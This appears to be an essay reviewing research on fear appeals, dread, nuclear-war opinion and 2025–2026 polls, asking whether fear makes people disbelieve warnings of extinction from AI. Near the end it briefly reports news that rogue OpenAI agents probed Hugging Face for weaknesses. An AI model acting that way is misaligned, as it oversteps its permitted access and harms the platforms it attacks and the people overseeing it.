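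The largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), covered 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, a more frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations further towards its advice than a milder message or none. The effect is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group is further towards the advice than about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, moderately and highly frightening messages worked about equally well.

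The outcomes were attitudes (such as disliking speeding), intentions (such as planning to learn breast self-examination) and behaviour (such as getting a vaccination), none of which directly measures belief. A person could follow a message's advice because doing so is easy and might help, while doubting that the danger is great. Still, if fear usually made people decide that a danger was unreal, they would be unlikely to take more precautions against it, so the results are indirect evidence against motivated disbelief as a general response to frightening messages. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how frightened people felt. In those samples, the messages frightened people one standard deviation more than the comparison messages did.

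An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), included measures of belief and defensive reactions. The table shows the average correlations from Allen and Witte's French version.

| What the message made stronger | What researchers measured | Kind of outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | Perceived severity | Belief | 0.44 |
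| The reader's own risk | Perceived susceptibility | Belief | 0.30 |
| Fear | Attitude | Attitude | 0.14 |
| Fear | Intention | Intention | 0.11 |
| Fear | Behaviour | Behaviour | 0.15 |
| Fear | Defensive reactions | Mixed | 0.20 |

Perceived susceptibility is the extent to which people think the harm could happen to them, and is the closest of these outcomes to an estimate of probability. Messages that stressed people's own risk raised it, as ordinary persuasion would. If motivated disbelief were the usual response, the messages would have lowered it. But researchers often used susceptibility ratings to check that their messages were working, and may have discarded messages that failed in early trials, so the figure could overstate how well such messages work elsewhere.

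The last row of the table gives the denial claim some support. More frightening messages produced more defensive reactions, and this effect was slightly larger than the effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. People who reacted more defensively also tended to follow the advice less. But the measure of defensive reactions combines denying that one is at risk, trying not to think about the danger because it is too frightening, and ignoring a message because it seems manipulative. Only the first is disbelief in the danger, and the combined figure does not show how much of the reaction it accounts for. People who suspect manipulation may also not be frightened at all.

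### Threats without a remedy

Witte's extended parallel process model aims to explain when people respond to a threat by protecting themselves and when they respond defensively. According to Allen and Witte, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore warnings about it and don't become afraid. If it seems serious and likely, they become frightened and consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they think both are true, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, for instance by denying the threat.

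The theory describes precisely how fear could lead to denial, and it resembles Meindertsma's view that people resist the idea of extinction because they feel powerless. Under the theory, a warning that AI may kill everyone, with no suggestion of what an ordinary reader could do, is close to the kind most likely to cause denial. But the theory also allows for people who consider the warning, find it improbable and forget about it without ever being afraid. An observer may not be able to distinguish them from people in denial.

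The evidence supports a mild version of the theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they assured people that they could act or that acting would help. But messages without such assurances still had a positive average effect, somewhere between 0.13 and 0.29 standard deviations, so people did not generally turn against them.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* found that defensive reactions were greatest when a message combined strong fear with weak assurance about the remedy. Stronger assurance on its own reduced defensiveness only slightly, with a correlation of −0.11. Threat and efficacy did not interact significantly in their effect on persuasion, so the benefit of a stronger threat did not clearly depend on how effective the remedy seemed. Allen and Witte had expected that when the remedy was weak, a strong threat would be no more persuasive than a weak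 one, but it was more persuasive. They suggest there may have been too few studies to detect the interaction.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants to separate the effects of the two kinds of efficacy information. They looked only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective, but telling people that they were capable of it made no difference. Fear appeals worked no worse when they cast doubt on the recommended action, for example by describing breast self-examination as less effective at finding cancer, although earlier theorists had thought that such messages might backfire.

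Critics of fear appeals point to a much smaller meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, which included only studies of behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín report that it found no significant overall effect, but that frightening messages changed behaviour more when people had high efficacy of both kinds. The second finding is closer to what Witte's theory predicts, but it is based on only six to eight comparisons.

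Nearly all of this research is about threats that people can do something about, such as tooth decay, HIV or road accidents. Even a message that doesn't mention remedies is usually about a disease that people know they can see a doctor about. Research on attitudes to nuclear war deals with a threat closer to extinction. Most participants in the fear-appeal experiments also had to read or watch the whole message, whereas at home they could have stopped reading or changed the channel. The experiments may therefore miss much of the avoidance in ordinary life, including the indirect kind of denial in which people never hear the arguments.

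### Reminders of death

Terror management theory predicts, more specifically, that messages that mention death will make people cling to their culture's beliefs and to their self-esteem. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed the theory in the 1980s from the idea that humans, unlike other animals, know they will die and would be terrified if they had no way of managing the thought. According to the theory, people manage it by feeling that they are valuable members of a culture that will outlast them.

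The theory distinguishes defences by when they occur. While people are consciously thinking about death, they use proximal defences, such as telling themselves they are healthy or that the warning is exaggerated. Once the thought has faded, they use distal defences, such as defending their country or pursuing something that makes them feel worthwhile. The claim that fear makes people deny the threat from AI relies on proximal defences, because distal ones could lead people towards almost any view of AI, depending on what their culture values. A person who believes in technological progress might become more hopeful about AI, while one who believes humans should not play God might become more hostile to it.

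Tannenbaum and colleagues tested some of the theory's predictions on fear appeals, using the 89 of their 248 samples that had received messages mentioning death. If people first reject such a message and become more receptive once the thought of death fades, mentioning death should help a message more when researchers measure the outcome after a delay. The theory also predicts that mentioning death makes people more willing to take up things that boost their self-esteem, such as dieting, and less willing to give up things that do so, such as tanning. The data supported neither prediction. The test was incomplete because there were too few studies to examine how delay and self-esteem work together, and the outcomes were again attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

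The theory's best-known experimental effect has also failed to replicate in a large study. In a 1994 study by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject, then read one essay praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. Many Labs 4, a project led by Richard Klein, repeated the study with more than 2,000 participants at 21 American sites. The effect was close to zero both at sites that followed advice from the original researchers and at sites that worked from the published description.

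Pyszczynski, Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger replied that the project had departed from its own plan, which called for at least 40 participants in each condition at each site. Several sites had fallen short. When the three excluded those sites, they found the predicted effect at the ones that had followed the original researchers' advice. Their complaint about procedure is fair, but their analysis uses only a small part of the data. Julia Haaf and colleagues later reanalysed the results under many different rules about whom to include. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, and their estimates of its size ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations. Most of the older experiments had only a few dozen people in each group, too few to reliably detect an effect of even 0.18.

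Many Labs 4 makes terror management theory a poor basis for claims about how the public will respond to talk of extinction, including the argument by Trippenbach and colleagues. It tested a distal defence, so it doesn't rule out that people sometimes dismiss a warning while thinking about death. The experiments on caffeine warnings and electric shocks are better evidence for motivated disbelief, and they don't depend on the theory.

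## How extinction differs from nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks

Extinction from AI has never happened, and nobody would be left to remember it if it did. Psychologists learned about dread by studying hazards such as reactor failures and train bombings, which have happened and which people far away have seen in pictures. Findings about these hazards could be sound and still not apply to extinction. The table compares four prospects on features that might affect how frightened people are, or how likely they think a disaster is.

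| Feature | Nuclear power accident | Terrorist attack | Nuclear war | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | A few serious accidents | Many attacks | Two cities bombed in 1945, but no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons | None |
| Vivid images | Wrecked reactors, evacuated towns | News footage | Hiroshima, mushroom clouds, films | Mostly science fiction |
| Personal control | Almost none | Very little | Almost none | Almost none |
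| Ability to avoid exposure | Some, by living far from a plant | Often, by avoiding likely targets | Very little | None |
| Benefits | Electricity, which has other sources | None for the public | None from a war, though many people think the weapons deter attack | AI is useful to many people every day |

Being unable to control a danger is easy to confuse with being unable to avoid it. An airline passenger can't stop a hijacker, but she can take the train instead. Nobody has a similar way to avoid the risk of extinction, so the best-known evidence of how dread affects people outside the laboratory is hard to apply to it.

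### Travel after 11 September 2001

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,600 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because people drove instead of flying. He uses "dread risk" to mean a rare event that kills many people at once, rather than the statistical factor from the rating studies. He contrasts such events with medical errors, which by his figures kill at least 44,000 patients a year in American hospitals but deter few people from going to one.

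Airlines' passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. No records show who replaced a flight with a drive, so Gigerenzer looked at total road traffic. He reasoned that if people were replacing flights, traffic should rise most on rural interstate highways, where Americans do much of their long-distance driving, and the increase should shrink as the attacks faded from people's minds. The table shows the increase in miles driven over the same months a year earlier.

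| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

Gigerenzer estimated the deaths by comparing the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in 1996–2000. He subtracted another nine crashes a month because the figures for 2001 had been slightly above average even before the attacks. This left 1,505 extra fatal crashes between October 2001 and September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

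His first analysis, which Science News reported in *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, covered only the last three months of 2001 and found 353 extra deaths. Other researchers disputed this figure. One team reanalysed the same three months and found no significant national increase in driving or in deaths. It did find more deaths in the Northeast, and suggested that people living near the attacks drove worse because of stress. But its test of miles driven used only nine data points and could easily have missed an increase in driving. Another team used the trend in early 2001 as its baseline and estimated 1,018 extra deaths.

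Fear was probably not the only reason people drove more, since new security checks had also made flying less convenient. A later comparison of states found that driving rose more in those closer to New York, where people had reported more stress. Highway miles per inhabitant predicted the increase better than closeness to New York did. Fear probably led some people to drive more, but how many of them died as a result is very uncertain.

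Europeans reacted differently to attacks on their own transport. In March 2004, terrorists bombed four commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains, but only for about two months, and they also drove less, so fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spaniards didn't switch to driving because Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and because decades of terrorism had made them treat an attack more as a calculated risk. After the London bombings of July 2005, people used the Underground less and cycled more. Over the next six months, there were 214 more cycling casualties than expected, but no detectable increase in car accidents.

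All these reactions followed an event people had just seen on the news. Gigerenzer considers the explanation that humans evolved to learn from a single case to avoid whatever kills many of their group at once, though he thinks this is insufficient by itself. On this theory, extinction should be the most frightening prospect, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

The travel figures also don't show what people believed. Someone who cancelled a flight may have thought another hijacking was likely, or may have thought it very unlikely but too horrible to risk, as probability neglect would predict. People who were afraid to fly could also drive instead, which felt safer. Fear of extinction could be just as strong without changing behavior in any measurable way, because people have no such alternative.

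### Nuclear war as the nearest case

Nuclear war resembles extinction from AI more closely than nuclear accidents or terrorist attacks do. It could kill most of the people who answer a survey about it, and one person can do very little to prevent it. However, nuclear weapons exist and work, and governments have threatened to use them, whereas people still dispute whether AI could kill everyone.

*People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), by the social psychologist Susan Fiske, reviewed what American adults believed, felt and did about the threat. An earlier version, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), draws on more than 50 studies. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about half of Americans thought a nuclear war in the next ten years was unlikely, and about a quarter thought it fairly likely. In two local surveys, people put the chance of one within their lifetimes at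 an average of one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. Nationally, about 70% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s.

Many Americans therefore thought there was a substantial chance of a war that would kill them. Fear may have lowered their estimates somewhat, but it did not generally make them dismiss the possibility. When researchers asked how they felt about nuclear war, people reported fear, worry and sadness, but they seldom thought about it. Although 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, most never wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign.

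Fiske compares the average American to a friend of hers with cancer, who believes she has a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend rarely worries and lives normally. Some people call her brave and others say she is denying reality, but she knows the odds and will state them if asked. In the terms used for responses to AI risk, her behavior is avoidance or inaction rather than disbelief.

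Fiske also does not think that the public's inaction needs a special explanation. Most people pay little attention to politics and at most vote, and they may be right that their own protest would have no effect on nuclear policy. She warns researchers who worry about nuclear war not to assume that everyone else is just as worried and has suppressed it. The same warning applies to people who are frightened of AI and think that calm people must be hiding their fear.

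Antinuclear activists differed from other Americans mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often and believing that citizens could help prevent it. They also tended to imagine it more concretely, picturing burning buildings and mutilated bodies, while most people gave abstract descriptions such as "utter destruction". Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nuclear war was fairly likely but did not report being worried, apparently because they expected to live through it. A group that one team of researchers called altruistic fatalists also reported little anxiety, although they thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent. Calm people may therefore think a catastrophe is just as likely as frightened people do.

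In November 1983, American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. It showed vividly what most people had imagined only vaguely, and dozens of studies measured its effects. According to Fiske, people thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks and became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought nuclear war was. This counts against both the idea that vivid images generally make a disaster seem likelier and the idea that terror generally makes people disbelieve it will happen.

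Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) disagree with Fiske on this point in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and report that estimates of the probability of nuclear war changed. They describe the reactions overall as depressive. People thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. This doesn't fit well with the theory that people retreat into denial when they are frightened and feel helpless.

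However, people can easily state an intention without acting on it. Fiske reports that the film did not prompt large numbers of letters or calls to the White House or Congress, and that people who contacted antinuclear groups mainly wanted information. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred in people who had not watched the film, which the two researchers attribute to the publicity around it. They therefore had no comparison group unaffected by the film, and other events in those weeks could account for part of the change.

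Surveys from the 1980s also show that alarm need not rise with publicity. In a University of Chicago thesis, Powell notes that predictions of imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when *The Day After* appeared. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) argued that activists' frightening "bombing run" tactics had numbed many people, and recommended appealing to emotions such as love and hope. Numbing could explain the falling predictions, but people may also have come to think war less likely for political reasons.

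Most of this evidence is about 40 years old, and newer research has added little to it. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reviews 256 suitable articles published since 1987. Only 22% of them used samples representative of the general population, and only eight measured feelings with a previously validated questionnaire. One such questionnaire classifies overly optimistic views of humanity's ability to deal with nuclear weapons as "denial", so it could count people as being in denial whether or not they were afraid. Interest has revived since 2020, but mostly among political scientists studying support for nuclear policies and for using the weapons. Kause says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* that she had studied risk for ten years without coming across nuclear weapons in her field.

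### Underrating extinction without fearing it

People may also underrate a catastrophe because nothing reminds them of it. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies mismanage rare catastrophes for reasons that do not apply to ordinary shared problems such as overfishing. Fishing communities can see their catch shrink and agree on limits. People cannot learn this way from a disaster that has never happened, and no one would survive extinction to learn from it. Wiener considers this a better argument for precaution than uncertainty is.

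The availability heuristic makes the problem worse, since nobody can remember a human extinction. Suppose dams of a certain type each have a 1% chance of bursting every year. After 50 years, about 40% of them will have burst, and people who live below the others will have heard about it. If extinction also had a 1% chance every year, anyone alive to answer a survey after 50 years would have seen no extinctions. A record without disasters is therefore much less reassuring about extinction than about dams. It is even less informative about extinction from AI, because a system capable of killing everyone would be new.

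Wiener thinks this reverses the usual disagreement between experts and the public. The public tends to worry more than experts about dangers that people have experienced, as it did about nuclear power, but he expects experts to worry more about rare catastrophes. His explanation does not require anyone to be afraid. However, the denial claim would also predict that the public worries less than the experts who issue warnings, so finding such a gap would not show which explanation is right.

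Another reason is psychic numbing, a term with two meanings. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used it for people who had stopped feeling anything about the nuclear threat, which is close to what people mean by public denial about AI. Paul Slovic instead uses it for the tendency of feelings to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. If, for example, concern rose with the square root of the number of deaths, a disaster that killed 8 billion people would feel only 10 times as bad as one that killed 80 million, despite killing 100 times as many.

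*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which numbing and other biases increased support for nuclear strikes. So people do not always reject using a weapon that can kill huge numbers of people. Kause and colleagues caution that the short scenarios in this kind of research probably only partly resemble real decisions in a nuclear crisis.

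Numbing in Slovic's sense affects how bad extinction feels, not how likely it seems, so it could explain why people do little about the risk but not why they think it improbable. It is also a problem for the claim that fear makes people deny the risk, because if the death of everyone feels only somewhat worse than a large disaster, people have less fear to drive that denial than the size of the loss would suggest.

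People also show no special concern for extinction in their moral judgments. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Schubert (2018) explained in a talk that Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because extinction would also destroy humanity's whole future. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million, so anyone who counts just the immediate deaths will see the first as greater.

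Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a slightly altered version of Parfit's prediction with 2,507 people from the British and American public and British universities. Participants thought that human extinction should be prevented, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Fear of death doesn't easily explain that difference, and people may think of a species when asked about animals and of individual victims when asked about humans. The study measured how bad people thought extinction would be, so it doesn't show how frightening or likely they find it.

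### What carries over from nuclear power

Extinction from AI has the central features of the dread factor, since it would kill everyone and individuals could not protect themselves. People could also react strongly to it even though it has no precedent, just as members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first for risk before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Hiroshima and decades of weapons tests had already given people images of what nuclear energy could do. Images of AI come mostly from films about killer robots, which may make extinction easier to imagine but also easier to take for fiction. Few people ever deal with a reactor, and its electricity is the same as any other, whereas millions use chatbots, and liking them may make AI seem safer.

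The largest difference is that people disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that a reactor could release radiation, and argued about how often that would happen and how many people it would kill.

The findings on nuclear power are therefore a fairly good guide to how dreadful people will find extinction from AI, and perhaps to how strictly they will want governments to regulate the technology, but a poor guide to how probable they will think it is. Research on nuclear war suggests that even people who give such a catastrophe a substantial probability may rarely think about it and do nothing to prevent it.

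## What people believe about extinction from AI

The claim that fear makes people reject the possibility of extinction from AI assumes that many people do reject it. In American polls from 2025 and 2026, between 27% and 73% of respondents said that AI was likely to end humanity or that they were concerned it might, depending largely on the question. In the three polls that reported how many people chose the most dismissive answer, only 11% to 16% did.

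### What the polls found

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely and 14% not likely at all. In total, 53% thought it likely (the two figures add up to 54% because of rounding).

Other answers in the same poll make it hard to believe that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, as this result implies if taken literally. 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must therefore have called both predictions likely, although the two nearly contradict each other. And only 47% said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than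 called it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Many people who choose "somewhat likely" probably mean little more than that the idea sounds plausible.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought humanity could go extinct but did not name AI as a top-two issue. If those 25% all come from the 27%, more than nine in ten voters who called extinction from AI likely thought at least two other issues mattered more.

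"Don't care" is a harsh description of these voters, because someone can be worried about AI and still choose the cost of living and health care when allowed only two issues. But the result is good evidence that people can fail to act on a danger without disbelieving in it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives. He does not attribute the result to fear.

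In a poll of 1,099 citizens by YouGov (2026), 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Two polls later that year, in September, produced higher figures. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, in which 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

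| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | It is very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
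| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

Only a small minority of people dismiss the idea outright. In polls, 14% told Yahoo/YouGov that the destruction of humanity was "not likely at all", while 16% told YouGov and 11% told Quinnipiac that they were not at all concerned. These numbers do not fit well with PauseAI's view that most people first respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief. However, agreeing with a pollster takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. Someone could tell a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity and then laugh when a relative brings it up, and PauseAI's campaigners would be more likely to encounter the laughter.

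### How the wording changes the answer

A question about concern does not measure belief very well. A comment on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that YouGov's question is ambiguous. Respondents could take it to mean how concerned they are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad extinction would be. A mother can be very concerned about meningitis while knowing that her child will almost certainly never get it. This probably explains part of the gap between the 45% who told YouGov they were concerned in spring 2026 and the 27% who told The Argument about two months later that extinction was likely.

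Asking what AI "could" do also produces a higher figure than asking what it "will" do. In Quinnipiac's question, AI only "could" "potentially" "threaten" human survival, and people can accept that while still expecting humanity to come through unharmed. YouGov asked whether AI "will cause the end" of the human race and found concern 28 points lower.

The difference in answer options explains some of the 28-point gap. In YouGov's poll, 18% of respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the concerned share in YouGov's poll from 45% to about 55%. The rest of the gap could come from the wording or from the news in September, but comparing the two polls doesn't show how much each contributed.

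Small differences between polls can also be due to chance. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should have been at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI in another poll. The two polls used different samples, each with several points of sampling error.

AI looks much less alarming when people have to compare it with other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens which causes were most likely to lead to human extinction and let them choose up to three. Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, climate change by 34%, a pandemic by 26%, an asteroid by 22%, and robots or AI by 16%. The other 84% didn't necessarily reject extinction from AI, because someone could think AI fairly dangerous and still put it fourth. The limit of three also affects comparisons between groups.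 12% of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

Extinction also causes less concern than smaller harms from AI do. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. YouGov asked about 15 such harms, and the one that caused the least concern was the reinforcement of social biases. Even so, 37% were very concerned about it, about twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race. If concern depended only on how dreadful a harm is, extinction would rank first. But people have already encountered many of the smaller harms. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 56% had come across something made by AI that they first took for real. People may be less concerned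 about extinction because they think it less likely, and denial is only one of several possible reasons for thinking so.

Asking for a number removes some of the ambiguity. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, the most common answer was near 1%, but the median was near 15%, meaning that half of the respondents gave about that figure or more. A journalist could use the 1% figure to report that the public dismisses the danger. The median would put the typical American within the 10–20% range that Axios gives for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI.

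A poll can also make agreement look like rejection. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% would probably call it "not very likely", since she thinks survival is far more likely. Yahoo/YouGov would count her among the 47% who think the destruction of humanity unlikely. But her estimate is above Hubinger's minimum of 10%, although his figure covered only the next decade. Many apparent sceptics may therefore believe roughly what the people issuing the warnings believe, but describe it in calmer words.

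The estimates are rough. Someone with no idea may write 50%, and few people would think of writing 0.001%, so a survey of this kind probably overstates the typical belief. People in denial are most likely to be found among those who answered near 1%. If fear made some people dismiss extinction completely and left others unaffected, there would be a cluster of very low answers and many much higher ones. But the same pattern would appear if some people found the arguments about AI convincing and others did not.

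### Who has become more concerned

YouGov first asked 20,810 adults its question about the end of the human race in 2023, and asked it again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more from 2025.

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
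| November–December 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Overall concern fell and then recovered, and by spring 2026 it was almost the same as three years earlier. During those years, AI became far more capable and far more people used it. The political makeup of those concerned changed greatly, however. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

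Politics is a more natural explanation for this difference than fear of death. The Express Tribune notes that President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treats AI as an economic priority, and people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Fear of death is a poor explanation because conservatives and liberals both expect to die, and nothing suggests that conservatives became much more afraid of death between 2023 and 2026.

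Democrats have also lost confidence in AI while Republicans have gained it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, though overall confidence had barely changed. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted after the alarm in September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

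People who say they know more about AI do not seem to be less concerned about it. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as likely as others to be concerned that some technology would end the human race (43% against 41%). If they were in denial because their careers depended on technology, they should have been less concerned than the public. But this is only weak evidence about AI researchers, because the technology industry includes phone shops as well as AI laboratories.

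Frequent users of AI tend to see it more favourably. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. This fits the idea that liking a technology makes it seem safer, although people who already thought well of AI may have been more willing to use it. Even so, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI.

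### September 2026 as a test

In September 2026, a frightening warning about AI reached a huge audience within days, creating something close to a natural experiment. Coxon's resignation post accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and had more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. Belief in extinction from AI should have fallen afterwards if fear usually makes people reject the idea, and risen if dread usually makes a danger seem likelier.

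To see which happened, one would need the same question asked shortly before and shortly after. Quinnipiac did repeat one of its questions. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September the figure was 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The alarm apparently did not change how people expected AI to affect their daily lives. But someone could easily come to fear that AI will kill everyone in ten years and still find it useful for writing emails, so this result is weak evidence about people's views on extinction.

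The other comparisons involve questions that are too different or dates that are too far apart. The Argument's 27% in June and Politico's 63% in September don't show that belief more than doubled, because the first poll asked whether extinction was likely and the second whether there was at least a moderate risk of it. YouGov's figures by ideology use the same question, but they compare September 2026 with 2023. So liberals may have become more concerned well before Coxon resigned, and the change in Democrats' confidence in AI by August suggests that many of them did.

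Even a matching pair of polls would have been hard to interpret, because other events could also have changed opinion. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had called for slower development. The Express Tribune was also reporting that rogue OpenAI agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two months before a major hack. Opinion of AI had already been getting worse. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Axios attributes the earlier decline to concerns about jobs, power bills and data centres.

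In September, many people also learned from the warning that researchers at leading AI companies thought extinction was a real possibility, which gave them a reason to raise their own estimates whether or not they were frightened. A passenger who hears a pilot say that the plane might crash will be afraid and will think a crash more likely, but her fear may not be why she changed her mind.

The September polls count against the strongest form of the denial claim, that a frightening warning makes most of the public dismiss the danger. Days after the alarm, 37% of Americans in a Politico poll said there was a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity, or that it was almost certain that it could. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted development slowed rather than stopped.

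Politico's poll also tested a explanation that PauseAI thinks people turn to for comfort, that AI companies are hyping their product. 26% said that AI leaders' warnings were marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed what they were saying. The 26% need not have been frightened to reach their view, since it is sensible to be suspicious of a company with a lot of money at stake, even when that suspicion leads to the wrong conclusion. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Axios notes that Hubinger's statement came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

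### Experiments with alarming messages

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of other news because researchers randomly choose who sees the message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the largest experimental study on this subject in 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It included three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits.

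The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms. Critics who thought that talk of extinction was a distraction had mainly worried that it would reduce concern about those harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks whichever headlines they read, as Americans were in YouGov's poll.

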